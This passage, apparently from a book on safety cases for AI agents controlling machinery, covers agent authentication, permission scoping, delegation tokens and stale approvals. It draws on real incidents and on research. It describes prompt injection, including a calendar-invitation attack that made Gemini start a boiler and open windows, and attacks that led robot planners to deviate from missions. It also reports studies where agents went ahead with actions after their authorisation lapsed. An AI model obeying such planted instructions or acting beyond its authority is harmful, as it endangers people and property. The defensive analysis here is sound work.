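The scheme depends on the gate's clock and memory. If a power failure sets the clock back a day, yesterday's commands look current again, and the gate has already deleted their nonces. Alternatively, the machine can issue a random number that the sender must sign along with the command. This needs no clock, but it adds a round trip to every command. The delay is negligible on a factory network but can exceed forty minutes between Earth and Mars.

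The order in which the gate records a command's nonce and runs the command has physical consequences. If the gate records the nonce first and loses power before acting, the command never runs. If it acts first and loses power before recording the nonce, the command may run twice. Losing a command to close a valve could be worse than closing it twice, but a crane should not repeat a lift.

Signing every message can be too slow for a control loop that runs in milliseconds. Many systems use signatures only at the start of a session, to agree on a shared secret key, and then attach to each message a short code calculated with that key. The receiver can still detect tampering. But both ends hold the key, so the code can't prove to an accident investigator which of them produced it, and a log of signed commands is better evidence.

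A stop command may need looser rules than a command to move, and a signature scheme may weaken during the decades that plant equipment stays in use. Both issues belong to later stages of the safety case.

### The same checks in ROS 2

In ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. Speed commands for the wheels usually travel on a topic called cmd_vel. In a default installation, any program that can reach the robot's network can publish on that topic, and the wheel controller cannot tell whether a command came from the navigation software or a visitor's laptop.

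SROS2 is a set of tools for switching on the security features of DDS, the messaging standard that most ROS 2 systems use. An administrator creates an enclave, a set of credentials, for each program or group of programs. Each enclave contains a private key, a certificate and a signed permissions file, which lists which topics the holder may publish to and which it may read. A separate signed governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether programs without a certificate may join.

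When two programs find each other on the network, they exchange certificates and each signs a random challenge from the other. The signatures prove that each program holds its private key at that moment, so replaying a recording of an earlier exchange does not work. The programs agree on shared keys, check each other's permissions and then protect their messages with the kind of codes described above.

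The permissions file can close gaps that a safety proof leaves open. In the nuclear inspection robot discussed earlier, any program able to send the right message could cancel an emergency stop. On a ROS 2 robot of that design, the administrator could allow only the safety monitor's enclave to publish on the stop topic, so an intruder would need the monitor's key to cancel a stop.

SROS2 leaves several of the five questions partly or wholly unanswered:

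- It identifies an enclave and not a principal. A planning agent that works for three operators presents the same certificate for all of them, and programs that run in the same process share one identity.
- Its rules concern topics and not values. A program that may publish on cmd_vel may ask for 0.2 metres per second or for 2.
- It does not reject a genuine command that has waited too long in a queue. ROS 2 has a separate setting, called lifespan, that discards old messages, but it sets no limit by default.

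Security is also off by default. When it is on, a program without valid credentials fails to start in "enforce" mode but starts without protection in "permissive" mode. An assessor should therefore ask for the settings on the delivered robot, because a robot can "support SROS2" and still have no authentication. The assessor should also check the certificates, because the standard tools issue ones that last ten years.

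### What NIST proposes for agents

Standards bodies have not yet settled how to identify an AI agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question came up repeatedly at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents. For a machine there are at least two reasons, which call for different information. One is to determine whether the gate should accept a command now, and the other is to let an investigator find out months later which model, with which settings, produced it.

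In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a laboratory project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would let access systems tell agents from people and decide what each agent may do. It would link an agent to the user who delegated the task, and each logged action to the agent that took it. It would also track the prompts and data behind an agent's decisions.

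The proposal relies on standards that companies already use, including OAuth, which issues tokens carrying limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Much of the rest consists of questions to the public. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Tying it to the software looks attractive for a safety case, because an unannounced model update would then invalidate the identity instead of passing unnoticed. However, a routine update could also lock the agent out of the plant.

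The suggested use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, none of which involves physical machinery. The project would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. An engineer who applies the results to a plant will have to consider failures that hardly matter in an office. For example, a one-minute outage of the server that issues tokens would only delay a calendar assistant, but it could leave a crane with a load in the air.

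The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on those comments, takes firmer positions. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It also warns against lending an agent a person's password, a practice South had also criticised.

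The post is just as critical of static API keys and bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever presents them. An agent that carries such a token between tools may leave usable copies in logs and configuration files. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly limited tokens and points to "proof of possession", in which the sender also has to sign with a private key, so a copied token is useless on its own.

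On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. The laboratory demonstration has moved more slowly, and the programme for Galluzzo's conference talk on 10 November still described it as planned.

### Default credentials on the Polish grid

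Most failures that have reached physical equipment involved older and simpler mistakes. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, an attacker damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, traces the damage in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* to the unmanned substations that connect the farms to the grid. The substations' firewalls accepted logins from anywhere on the internet without a second factor, and many devices behind them still had their default credentials.

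Most of the affected farms used a Hitachi controller that lets the grid operator monitor and control the substation remotely. The attacker logged in with the default account and loaded corrupted firmware, which left the controllers restarting endlessly. The default password could not establish who was logging in, and the controllers did not verify the firmware's signature. Hitachi had introduced signature checking in version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on, and none of those with a suitable device had done so. Of the four firmware versions that CERT Polska found in use, only the newest offered the feature, and an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that was fixed in a later version.

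The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. Generation continued because it did not depend on the damaged controllers. CERT Polska considers that the attacker had enough access to risk disrupting generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. A safety case could use the finding about grid stability, which follows from the size of the farms and the state of the grid, but it could not rely on an attacker choosing to wreck the controllers instead of using them to send commands.

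In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays, the independent safety functions that detect and isolate electrical faults. The relays had a built-in account with default credentials. Installing them as the manufacturer recommended would have disabled that account automatically. The same kind of mistake therefore exposed both the controls and the protection relays.

The operators' computers at the substations provide a rough comparison. The attacker got into those whose administrator account still had the password set at installation, and ran software that destroyed data. Where the password had been changed, the attacker tried to break it, failed and left the computer undamaged. Those sites may have been better run in other ways, so the password may not explain the whole difference. But the attacker was the same in both cases, and the logs record the failed attempts.

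Reusing passwords across sites, which CERT Polska describes as common in the industry, turns a local weakness into a regional one. Take 30 farms, and suppose (the figure is invented) that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking its password. With separate passwords, the expected loss is 0.3 farms a year. With one password for all, the chance that it leaks somewhere is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

and a leak exposes all 30, so the expected loss is about 7.8 farms a year. The average is 26 times as high, and the farms fail together, which is harder for a grid to absorb.

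### The turbine that did stop

A smaller heat and power plant fared worse the same morning. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack, which it describes in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attacker had moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network run by the grid operator and found one of the plant's controllers there, still using its default administrator credentials. From that controller, the attacker could reach the plant's other equipment.

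At about 7:00 the attacker switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, while the attacker was still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, and none of its customers lost heat or electricity.

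Besides the default password, the other weakness was that nothing checked the sending device. The mobile network allowed any connected device to contact any other, so a SIM card in a wind farm's router was enough to reach a power plant. In effect, being on the private network served as a credential. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted, and to trust them no more than the internet if they can't control the configuration.

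Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant first assumed that their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage only for information. The factory reset also erased the controllers' logs. If investigators had not already been looking for related attacks, a safety case based on the plant's incident history would have recorded the attack as a maintenance error. Backups and a quick response by staff limited the harm, but an assessor can test only the backups in advance.

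### A valve in Norway

In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in south-western Norway through a web control panel. The outflow rose to 497 litres per second above the required minimum and stayed there for four hours before anyone noticed, according to heise online's *Cyberattack*. This released about 7,200 cubic metres of extra water. The owner discovered the intrusion on 7 April and told the authorities three days later, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Norway later blamed pro-Russian hackers, as Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack* reports.

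Officials think the intruders exploited a weak password. If so, the system did check the principal, but the check was almost useless because a password that strangers can guess does not show who is using it. A check on the device, such as requiring a certificate installed only on the operators' computers, would have stopped an intruder who had only the password.

The harm was limited because the river could carry far more water than the open valve released. *One Weak Password, Full Process Control* (Tarnopolsky, 2025) puts the riverbed's capacity at 20,000 litres per second, about forty times the extra flow. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* cites the Norwegian energy news outlet Energiteknikk as reporting that the flow barely exceeded the dam's required minimum. The dam mainly serves a fish farm and supplies no electricity.

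Tarnopolsky, who works for a company that sells industrial security, concludes that safety depended on "sheer luck and detection". That seems to understate the physical limit. If the channel can carry the flow from a fully open valve, it will not overflow, no matter who opens the valve or how long it takes anyone to notice. Luck is still a fair description if nobody had worked this out beforehand. A safety case could make this claim explicitly, with evidence about the river's level in flood and about people who might be standing in the channel when the water rises.

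### Logged in, but not the owner

Consumer robots have failed in a different way. In February 2026 The Verge reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer a DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Azdoufal's software used the token from that one vacuum to log in to DJI's servers, and about 7,000 vacuums in other people's homes responded. Azdoufal could steer them and see and hear through their cameras and microphones.

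The login worked because the token was genuine. The server failed to check whether the token's holder had any right to the other machines, which makes this a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. With 7,000 owners and 7,000 vacuums, a server that checks only the login allows all 49 million possible pairs of owner and machine, although only 7,000 of them are legitimate.

A robot vacuum is light and slow, so the main damage was to privacy, although one that starts moving at night could trip somebody on a landing. DJI blamed a fault in how its servers validated permissions. It fixed the fault on the servers, which protected every vacuum without owners having to do anything.

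The same omission mattered more for the Unitree G1 EDU, a walking humanoid robot that weighs about 35 kilograms. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two flaws that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August. Either could give an attacker full control of the computer that makes the robot walk. One attack started over Bluetooth and needed a secret key specific to the robot. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot.

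The attack relied on both the missing ownership check and a programming error in the robot's Wi-Fi setup software, which gave an attacker who had the key full control of the walking computer. The other flaw did not depend on the Bluetooth route. Once an attacker has full control of that computer, any speed limit or authorisation gate running on it no longer counts as a protection, though a limit built into separate hardware might still work.

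Bluetooth's short range limited who could attempt the attack, and Laflamme used only two robots in one room to test how it might spread. Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, so the route through the cloud now requires an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier. But when The Hacker News published its report in late August, nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixed either flaw, so a company with one of these robots could not have shown an assessor that its own machine was repaired.

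In a third case, which became public in October, Azdoufal gained access to what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots, talking toys made by Energize Lab. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations and remotely change a robot's memory. A reporter from The Verge bought one of the toys to test this. After Azdoufal tampered with it, the toy called the reporter by the wrong name, invented a fatal car crash involving both parents and argued that the Earth is flat.

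Whatever the exact fault in the company's systems, no effective check stopped a stranger from altering someone else's toy. The exposed data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. The physical risk from a talking toy comes mainly from what it persuades a child to do. Some of the language model's safeguards still worked, and the toy warned against getting into a stranger's car when asked about it. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands, so a safety case could not rely heavily on those safeguards.

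Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. This undermines a common assumption in risk estimates that robots fail one at a time while the rest of the fleet can carry on. It also means that the safety case has to cover a server that the robot's buyer does not run and cannot inspect.

A robot can avoid some of this dependence by checking ownership itself. The owner would install a public key on the robot at handover, and the robot would then accept only commands signed by the owner or by someone the owner had authorised. The maker's server could still relay messages, but a mistake on the server would not let a stranger move the machine. The owner would have to look after a private key, and the maker would need a safe way to help owners who lose theirs, since a careless recovery service would bring back the flaw in Unitree's cloud.

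### A genuine agent can still be wrong

In the reporter's home, Azdoufal did not need to impersonate the toy. The robot was genuine and on the right account, but someone else had changed its memory. The same can happen to an agent that controls a plant. If a misleading document leads it to open a valve, the agent will sign the command with its own key, and the signature, nonce and expiry will all be correct.

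Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, as Enterprise Security Tech summarises it, recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, but also describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Booth and colleagues ask how to keep malicious instructions from reaching an agent and how to limit the damage once they do. Authentication helps limit the damage mainly by establishing which agent's permissions to restrict.

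## How far a permission reaches

After the gate identifies which agent sent a command, it has to check whether that agent is permitted to take the requested action. The scope of a permission is the set of actions it covers and the equipment, places and times to which it applies. An agent lowering a reservoir overnight needs to move one outlet valve. If its account also lets it start pumps and change alarm settings, anything that misleads the agent can affect the pumps and alarms too. Under least privilege, the water company would permit the agent only to move that valve.

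Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows beforehand which tools it will need. A conventional program uses the same functions on every run, so an administrator can list them. South notes that granting a flexible agent its permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege. For a machine, one option is to limit the physical result and let the agent choose how to achieve it.

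### A policy for the reservoir agent

An operating envelope puts such limits in a form that a gate can check. For the overnight job it might look like this (the figures are invented):

```
Agent:       agent 7, north district
Granted by:  duty operator
Action:      set the position of outlet valve 3
Level:       stay between 2.0 and 4.5 metres
Pressure:    stay below 6 bar in the outlet main
Rate:        move the valve at most 5 percentage points a minute
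Time:        22:00 tonight to 06:00 tomorrow
Delegation:  not allowed
```

The gate can check the action and the time using the command and a clock, but to check the rate limit, it must also record the valve's recent movements and add them up. Ten commands of 5 points each, sent within a minute, would each satisfy the limit but together move the valve by 50 points.

The policy needs a rate limit as well as a pressure limit because moving water has momentum. If a valve shuts almost instantly, the pressure behind it rises by about

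Δp = ρcΔv

where ρ is the density of water, c is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. In a steel main c is roughly 1,000 metres per second, so stopping water that flows at 1 metre per second adds about a million pascals, or 10 bar. The gauge may show a harmless 4 bar when the command arrives. By the time it shows 14, the surge has already hit the pipe.

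No command sets the water level directly, so the gate has to predict it. Let L be the present level, A the reservoir's surface area, q_in the inflow and q_out(u) the outflow with the valve at position u. If the company wants time T in hand to respond to a problem, the gate should accept position u only if

L + (q_in − q_out(u))T/A ≥ 2.0 metres

Suppose the reservoir has a surface area of 2,000 square metres and loses a net 0.1 cubic metres per second with the valve at 40 per cent. Its level then falls by 9 centimetres in half an hour. When the level is 2.30 metres, the gate accepts "open valve 3 to 40 per cent". When the level is 2.05 metres, the gate predicts a fall to 1.96 metres and refuses the same command from the same agent under the same permission.

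If the valve is already at 40 per cent, however, refusing new commands does not stop the reservoir from draining. The time limit has the same weakness, since the valve stays where it is when the permission ends at 06:00. A gate that only accepts or rejects commands cannot enforce these limits unless something else closes the valve.

### Limits that follow the machine's state

In the warehouse, conditions change in a fraction of a second. The robot described earlier needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, and when something blocks its view it has only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. A permission with a fixed limit of 1.2 metres per second would still allow it to carry on. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives a speed limit that depends on the clearance c:

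v ≤ b(√(τ² + 2(c − m)/b) − τ)

where b is the braking rate, τ the delay and m the safety margin, as before. The robot may travel at 1.2 metres per second with 0.95 metres of clearance, at 1.04 with 0.8 metres and at 0.66 with half a metre. At 0.2 metres it may not move forward at all. A fixed limit that was safe everywhere would have to suit the tightest spot in the building, and staff would soon want to raise it.

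The formula is only as good as the clearance figure, and Or includes the quality of that figure in the decision itself:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

Here a is the proposed action, s is the estimated state, C is the set of limits in force, and e is the evidence behind the estimate, such as sensor health and the age of the map. The decision ρ may be to authorise, modify or block the action, switch to a fallback, or escalate the action to a person.

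Without e, an out-of-date map can get past several checks. In Or's example, neither the filter for malicious instructions nor the low-level controller checks whether the map is current. The filter passes "move to the target pallet" because the request is harmless, and the controller may accept the speed because it relies on the same map.

If a command is a number, such as a speed, the gate can modify it by substituting the nearest value that satisfies every limit. The gate would cut the robot's speed from 1.2 to 1.04 metres per second, which is probably fine in an aisle. In other machines, the nearest permitted value could be a poor substitute. For example, a gripper that closes with half the requested force may drop what it is lifting.

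The check also takes time. If braking commands pass through the gate and it adds 0.1 seconds to the robot's delay, the stopping distance grows from 0.95 to 1.07 metres, so τ should include the gate's delay.

Or's review does not test a working gate. It appeared under the name of Or's company, STATE16, so readers should allow for a commercial interest in arguing for an independent authorisation layer. The argument about stopping distance is ordinary mechanics, so that interest does not affect whether it holds.

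### Delegation that can only narrow

An agent may split its task and pass the parts to sub-agents. South recommends that permissions narrow at every step, and that the service at the end of the chain be able to verify every step back to the original user. There are two main ways to narrow a permission. The agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or, with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions to its token without contacting the issuer. This would suit an unmanned pumping station with a poor connection, but it makes tokens harder to withdraw.

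A token of this kind is a capability, meaning that it carries a specific permission. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, compares capabilities with access control lists. An access control list records who may move each valve, while a capability gives an agent signed proof of what it may do. Lists work well for a plant with ten operators, but a sub-agent that exists for one minute would need an entry on the list of every valve it moves.

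In one worked example, a user gives a travel-planning agent a budget of 5,000 dollars. That agent gives a flight-booking agent authority for 1,500 dollars, which at first lets it hold seats but not pay for them. Before acting, the booking service checks that each grant in the chain narrows the one before it.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, a design for software agents, write the rule out exactly. A token covers an action a on a resource r. It also has a budget of b uses, an expiry time e and a number d of further delegations that it allows. A token derived from it, marked with primes, is valid only if

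a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Since d falls at every step, no chain can go on forever.

When a permission limits flow, power or weight, the gate has to add up what all the sub-agents are doing and compare the total with the parent's limit, as well as comparing each token with its parent. Suppose an agent may release up to 60 litres of water per second and gives each of three sub-agents, one per valve, permission to release 60. Each permission is within the agent's own limit, but together they allow 180. A pressure cap on a shared pipe doesn't need this sum, because one gauge measures the combined effect. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge in a footnote that whether one grant narrows another depends on the domain.

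A narrower permission can also be more dangerous than a wider one. Suppose an agent is permitted to start a pump and open the valve in front of it. If a sub-agent receives only the permission to start the pump, it has less authority, but it can run the pump against a closed valve and has no way to open it. In most software, removing a permission can only reduce the damage its holder can do. Some machine actions are safe only in combination with others, so an agent should delegate those actions together or not at all.

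### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a party that has valid permission and is tricked into misusing it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacker made Google's assistant Gemini a confused deputy by hiding an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, the calendar tool passed the title to the model. Gemini acted on the instruction only after the user's next ordinary remark, such as a word of thanks. It then used its smart-home tool to start a boiler, open a window or turn on the lights.

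The attacker never had to log in. The user's account, the assistant and its link to the devices were all genuine, so every identity check would have passed. The delay also defeats the simple safeguard of letting an assistant act only when its user has just spoken. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work against people who had not agreed to take part.

A narrower scope would have blocked it. The assistant needed only calendar access to answer that question, and with only that access it could not have opened the windows or run the boiler. But some requests need both permissions. If a user asks the assistant to warm the house by the end of the last meeting, the gate has to let it read the calendar and run the boiler, and must then check where each instruction came from.

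Suresh and Gao's design limits permission at the level of individual details in a command. Its gate issues a separate token for each tool call. In their sample banking policy, a token allows one transfer within 30 seconds. They found that this was not enough on its own, because an attacker can change the payee without changing the action. The policy therefore marks the payee as a protected detail, and the gate rejects any payee that appears only in untrusted text. At a pumping station, the protected details would include the valve number and the position.

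The researchers tested the design on two public benchmarks with about 2,000 attacked tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, no attack succeeded. Agents under attack completed the user's own task about as often with the gate as without it, within 4.18 percentage points. The researchers wrote the policies themselves while able to see the benchmarks' tools, and ran each condition once. The tasks involved bank accounts, messages and travel bookings, and it is easier to establish which payees are legitimate than which valve positions are safe.

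### Signed missions and labelled inputs

Chepuri and Srivastava apply similar ideas to robots in AuthGuard-R, the design behind the hospital delivery example. The operator signs a mission that specifies the robot and the allowed actions, objects and regions. It also sets numerical limits, conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time and the approvals that risky actions need. A language model may draft these fields from the operator's request, but the mission takes effect only after it passes fixed format checks and the operator confirms it. "Bring the package to the office" is too vague to sign until someone identifies the package and the office. The permission can also narrow as the job progresses. For example, an action allowed before pickup may be forbidden after delivery.

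The system gives every incoming value a provenance label that records its source, which may be the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, audio, a retrieved document, the robot's memory or the model. The policy lists which sources may change each field of the mission. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, for instance, but only an operator or supervisor may change the destination.

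A label does not indicate whether a value is true. When the camera reads the notice that sends packages to Station 103, the gate rejects the new destination because it came from the camera, and would do so even if Station 101 really were closed. The operator can then sign a new version of the mission, but the medicine waits in the corridor in the meantime.

The labels apply to individual fields because one prompt to the model may mix the operator's mission, text from the camera and the model's own earlier explanations. A single trust score for the whole prompt would be too high for the camera text or too low for the mission. The separate safety gate must still allow the action before the robot moves. A few emergency actions, such as stopping, have their own policy.

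In the 240 live trials mentioned earlier, the misleading instruction reached the model as an observation, such as a printed note or a transcript of speech. Half the trials used fixed attack templates that became more insistent over as many as three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model read the first copy's answer and rewrote the attack. Each of the four conditions below had ten trials for each of six kinds of deviation.

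| Model planning the mission | Attack | Deviations followed | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The totals combine kinds of deviation with very different rates. With the fixed templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the wrong object in all ten trials designed to make it do so, and deviated only once in the other fifty. Neither model used a tool or sensor that the mission had not granted. Different deviations matter in a warehouse and a hospital ward, so a safety case should use the rate for the deviation that matters on its own machine. Both models are also small, so their rates are a poor guide to the strongest planners of 2026.

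Rewriting the attacks made them less effective against Qwen2.5 7B. The rewritten attacks were therefore not the worst case, and a more capable attacker might have made either model deviate more often. The gate rejected all 109 deviations, whichever model proposed them.

Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote eleven unauthorised but physically harmless actions by hand. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended, and the two gates together rejected them all. The two gates also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test. Seven is too few to show that the gates rarely refuse legitimate actions, because gates that wrongly refused one in ten would still accept all seven 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

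The paper calls its results preliminary. The prototype evaluates symbolic descriptions of actions and has not yet been connected to a full simulator or a robot's control loop. The test software assigned the provenance labels, but a working robot would need a reliable way to track each value from the microphone or camera to the final command. The proofs also do not cover malicious operators.

A confused deputy can still do harm within its permission. If a mission allows either of two corridors, a false notice can determine which one the robot takes. A forged email might persuade the reservoir agent to hold the water at 2.0 metres all night. Its policy permits that level, but the town could run short of water in the morning. A tighter envelope reduces an attacker's options but also restricts how the agent can do its job.

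### Divided authority in a chemistry laboratory

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, connected an AI agent to a chemistry robot that runs reactions in a continuous flow. Over five days and 23 valid experiments, the agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30 to 59 per cent. A service called RoBridge sits between the agent and the robot and divides authority as follows:

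| Party | How it proves its identity | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A personal key, over the network | Request a setup, start and stop campaigns, submit experiments, read results |
| Technician | A name and PIN, only at the robot's own computer | Certify which vials are in place and correct the list if a run pauses |
| Operator | A key with a higher role | Everything the agent may do, plus taking the robot out of service and returning it |

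The agent cannot tell whether a vial is full or whether anyone has prepared the solution, so RoBridge does not rely on the agent for either fact. The agent proposes a layout, and RoBridge checks that the named holders exist and that no two vials share a place. A technician at the machine then edits the list until it matches the actual vials and signs it. No chemistry can start without that signature. The signing window runs only on the robot's computer and cannot be reached over the network, so someone with a stolen agent or operator key could not certify a layout from elsewhere.

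This works like a provenance rule in which a person is the only trusted source for certain physical facts. RoBridge also prevents people and software from interfering with each other by refusing new setup requests while a campaign is running and refusing to start campaigns during maintenance. By default it runs only simulations, and someone has to change a setting before it can operate real equipment. When RoBridge acts automatically, for example by restarting a campaign after a fault, it logs the action under a separate identity so that investigators do not mistake it for a person's decision.

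The arrangement is only as reliable as the technician's check. The robot had 19 vials in place for this campaign, and a technician certifying them late at night may overlook one. If that vial holds the wrong liquid, the record of who signed will help an investigation but won't prevent the mistake. Once a technician has certified a layout, someone with a stolen agent key can also start experiments using that layout. The limits on each experiment still apply, so they must be correct.

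### Correctly enforced, wrongly written

The safety argument includes the premise that a permission covers only actions that are safe in the machine's current state. This premise is tested hardest when the gate perfectly enforces a permission that somebody wrote wrongly. Chepuri and Srivastava found such a permission in their own trials. They had meant the robot to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission left out that condition. When the model proposed returning to base, the gate compared the action with the mission and accepted it. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate refused it.

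The rejection score could not have revealed this error, because the trials counted an action as a deviation only if it broke the signed mission. If the mission omits a condition, actions that violate that condition are not counted as deviations, and the gate still gets a perfect score when it accepts them. To find the error, someone has to compare an accepted action with what the operator meant.

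Möller and colleagues report two permitted ranges that were wider than the equipment could support, neither of which hurt anyone. The operator's table let the agent set a lamp to any brightness from 0 to 100 per cent, although the lamp had only five settings. RoBridge published those five settings, and the agent used them. In the other case, a liquid-mixing robot was permitted to use up to 60 per cent ethanol, but its stock solution and well size allowed only about 50 per cent. Nobody corrected the range beforehand, and the optimiser proposed 60 per cent. The control program recorded the impossible experiment as an extremely bad result, which pushed the next eight proposals below 20 per cent ethanol, away from the promising region.

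The lamp's settings came from a second description of the equipment, separate from the operator's table. A gate can use this method in general by enforcing the overlap of several sets of limits:

E = P ∩ H ∩ S

where P is what the principal permits, H is what the hardware can safely do and S is what the site allows. Suppose the reservoir's outlet main can bear only 4 bar and the duty operator typed 6. If the engineers who rated the pipe keep their own file of limits, the gate will enforce 4 and can report the disagreement. This protection disappears if someone fills in the engineers' file by copying the operator's policy. It also can't supply a condition that is missing from every file, such as the one about the battery.

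Software can find some mistakes before a policy goes into use. Suresh and Gao's analyser looks for permissions that are dangerous in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out. It also finds tasks that no agent could complete because the policy's conditions conflict. For the reservoir, a similar tool could warn that one agent is allowed both to open the valve and to silence the low-level alarm. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that these checks don't make up for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source. Someone must also supply the physical limits, such as the pressure a pipe can bear.

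The principal can also review the permission, but designs differ on what that person should see. South suggests that AI translate a plain-language request into a formal policy, with the user approving the plain-language version. Chepuri and Srivastava have the operator confirm the structured mission instead. For a machine, confirming the structured version seems safer, because a translation error would appear there while the original sentence still looked right. But people notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one, so it might help to show the operator a few sample decisions, such as "return to base with the battery at 90 per cent: allowed".

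Better cryptography cannot reduce the risk from errors of this kind. If one mission in 200 lacked a condition that matters (an invented figure), a hospital robot that carries out 40 missions a day would work under a faulty permission about once every five days, however good its gate was.

A safety case should therefore make two separate claims, that the gate enforces the permission as written and that the permission as written is safe. Signatures, proofs and rejected attacks support only the first claim. Evidence for the second has to come from the kind of hazard analysis engineers would do for a machine with no AI, covering how much pressure the main can bear, how fast the valve may close and how low the reservoir can fall before the fire service runs short of water. If each line of the policy cites the analysis behind it, an engineer who later replaces the pipe will know which limit to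 change.

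## Permission withdrawn while the machine is moving

Even a correctly written permission can end before the machine finishes using it. After the gate accepts a command, the command spends time in a queue, on a network and in a controller, and the motion may last many seconds. The safety argument depends on the permission being valid when the action takes effect, and a check made only when the command reaches the gate cannot establish that.

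*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a language model decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait for an operator to confirm it. If someone pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command is still well formed, but it could start the conveyor while that person's hands are in it. D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap. Computer security has an older name for the same kind of flaw, time-of-check to time-of-use.

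The longer a command waits, the more likely the machine's situation is to have changed. D'Agati and colleagues compared hypothetical decisions with the production log of a job shop. Within a minute, the machine's situation had changed for fewer than 1 per cent of decisions, or 14 per cent if the planner decided just as the machine became idle. After an hour, the share was between 5 and 43 per cent, depending on how the plant schedules its work. These figures come from one log and measure changes in the machine's state, not withdrawn permissions.

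The last check on authorisation should sit outside the agent, because the agent may not notice that the facts behind an approval have changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five language models software tasks with the authorisation rule in the instructions, then changed those facts partway through. When a notice of the change arrived in time, three of the models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

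Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did, which is the problem of scope. Only five involved an approval that remained in force after something changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after it was approved.

An approval can also become out of date without anyone withdrawing it. In an experiment in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session of an agent queued a change to a file for approval. A second session then changed the file, and the first session's approved change overwrote the newer version. This happened in the only run that reached that point, so it shows the failure is possible but not how common it is. In a plant, the equivalent would be an approved command to open a valve to 40 per cent arriving just after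 another operator has deliberately closed it.

### Expiry, revocation and distance travelled

A revocation has to reach the machine to have any effect, whereas expiry needs only a working clock on the machine. A lease, which is a short-lived permission that has to be renewed regularly, uses both. The issuer can revoke it at any moment, and if the message gets lost, the lease soon runs out anyway. However, the machine also loses its permission when the service that renews leases fails.

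Suppose the warehouse robot from earlier checks its permission every P seconds. In the worst case, someone revokes the permission just after a check. Before it stops, the robot travels

d = v(P + δ) + v²/2b

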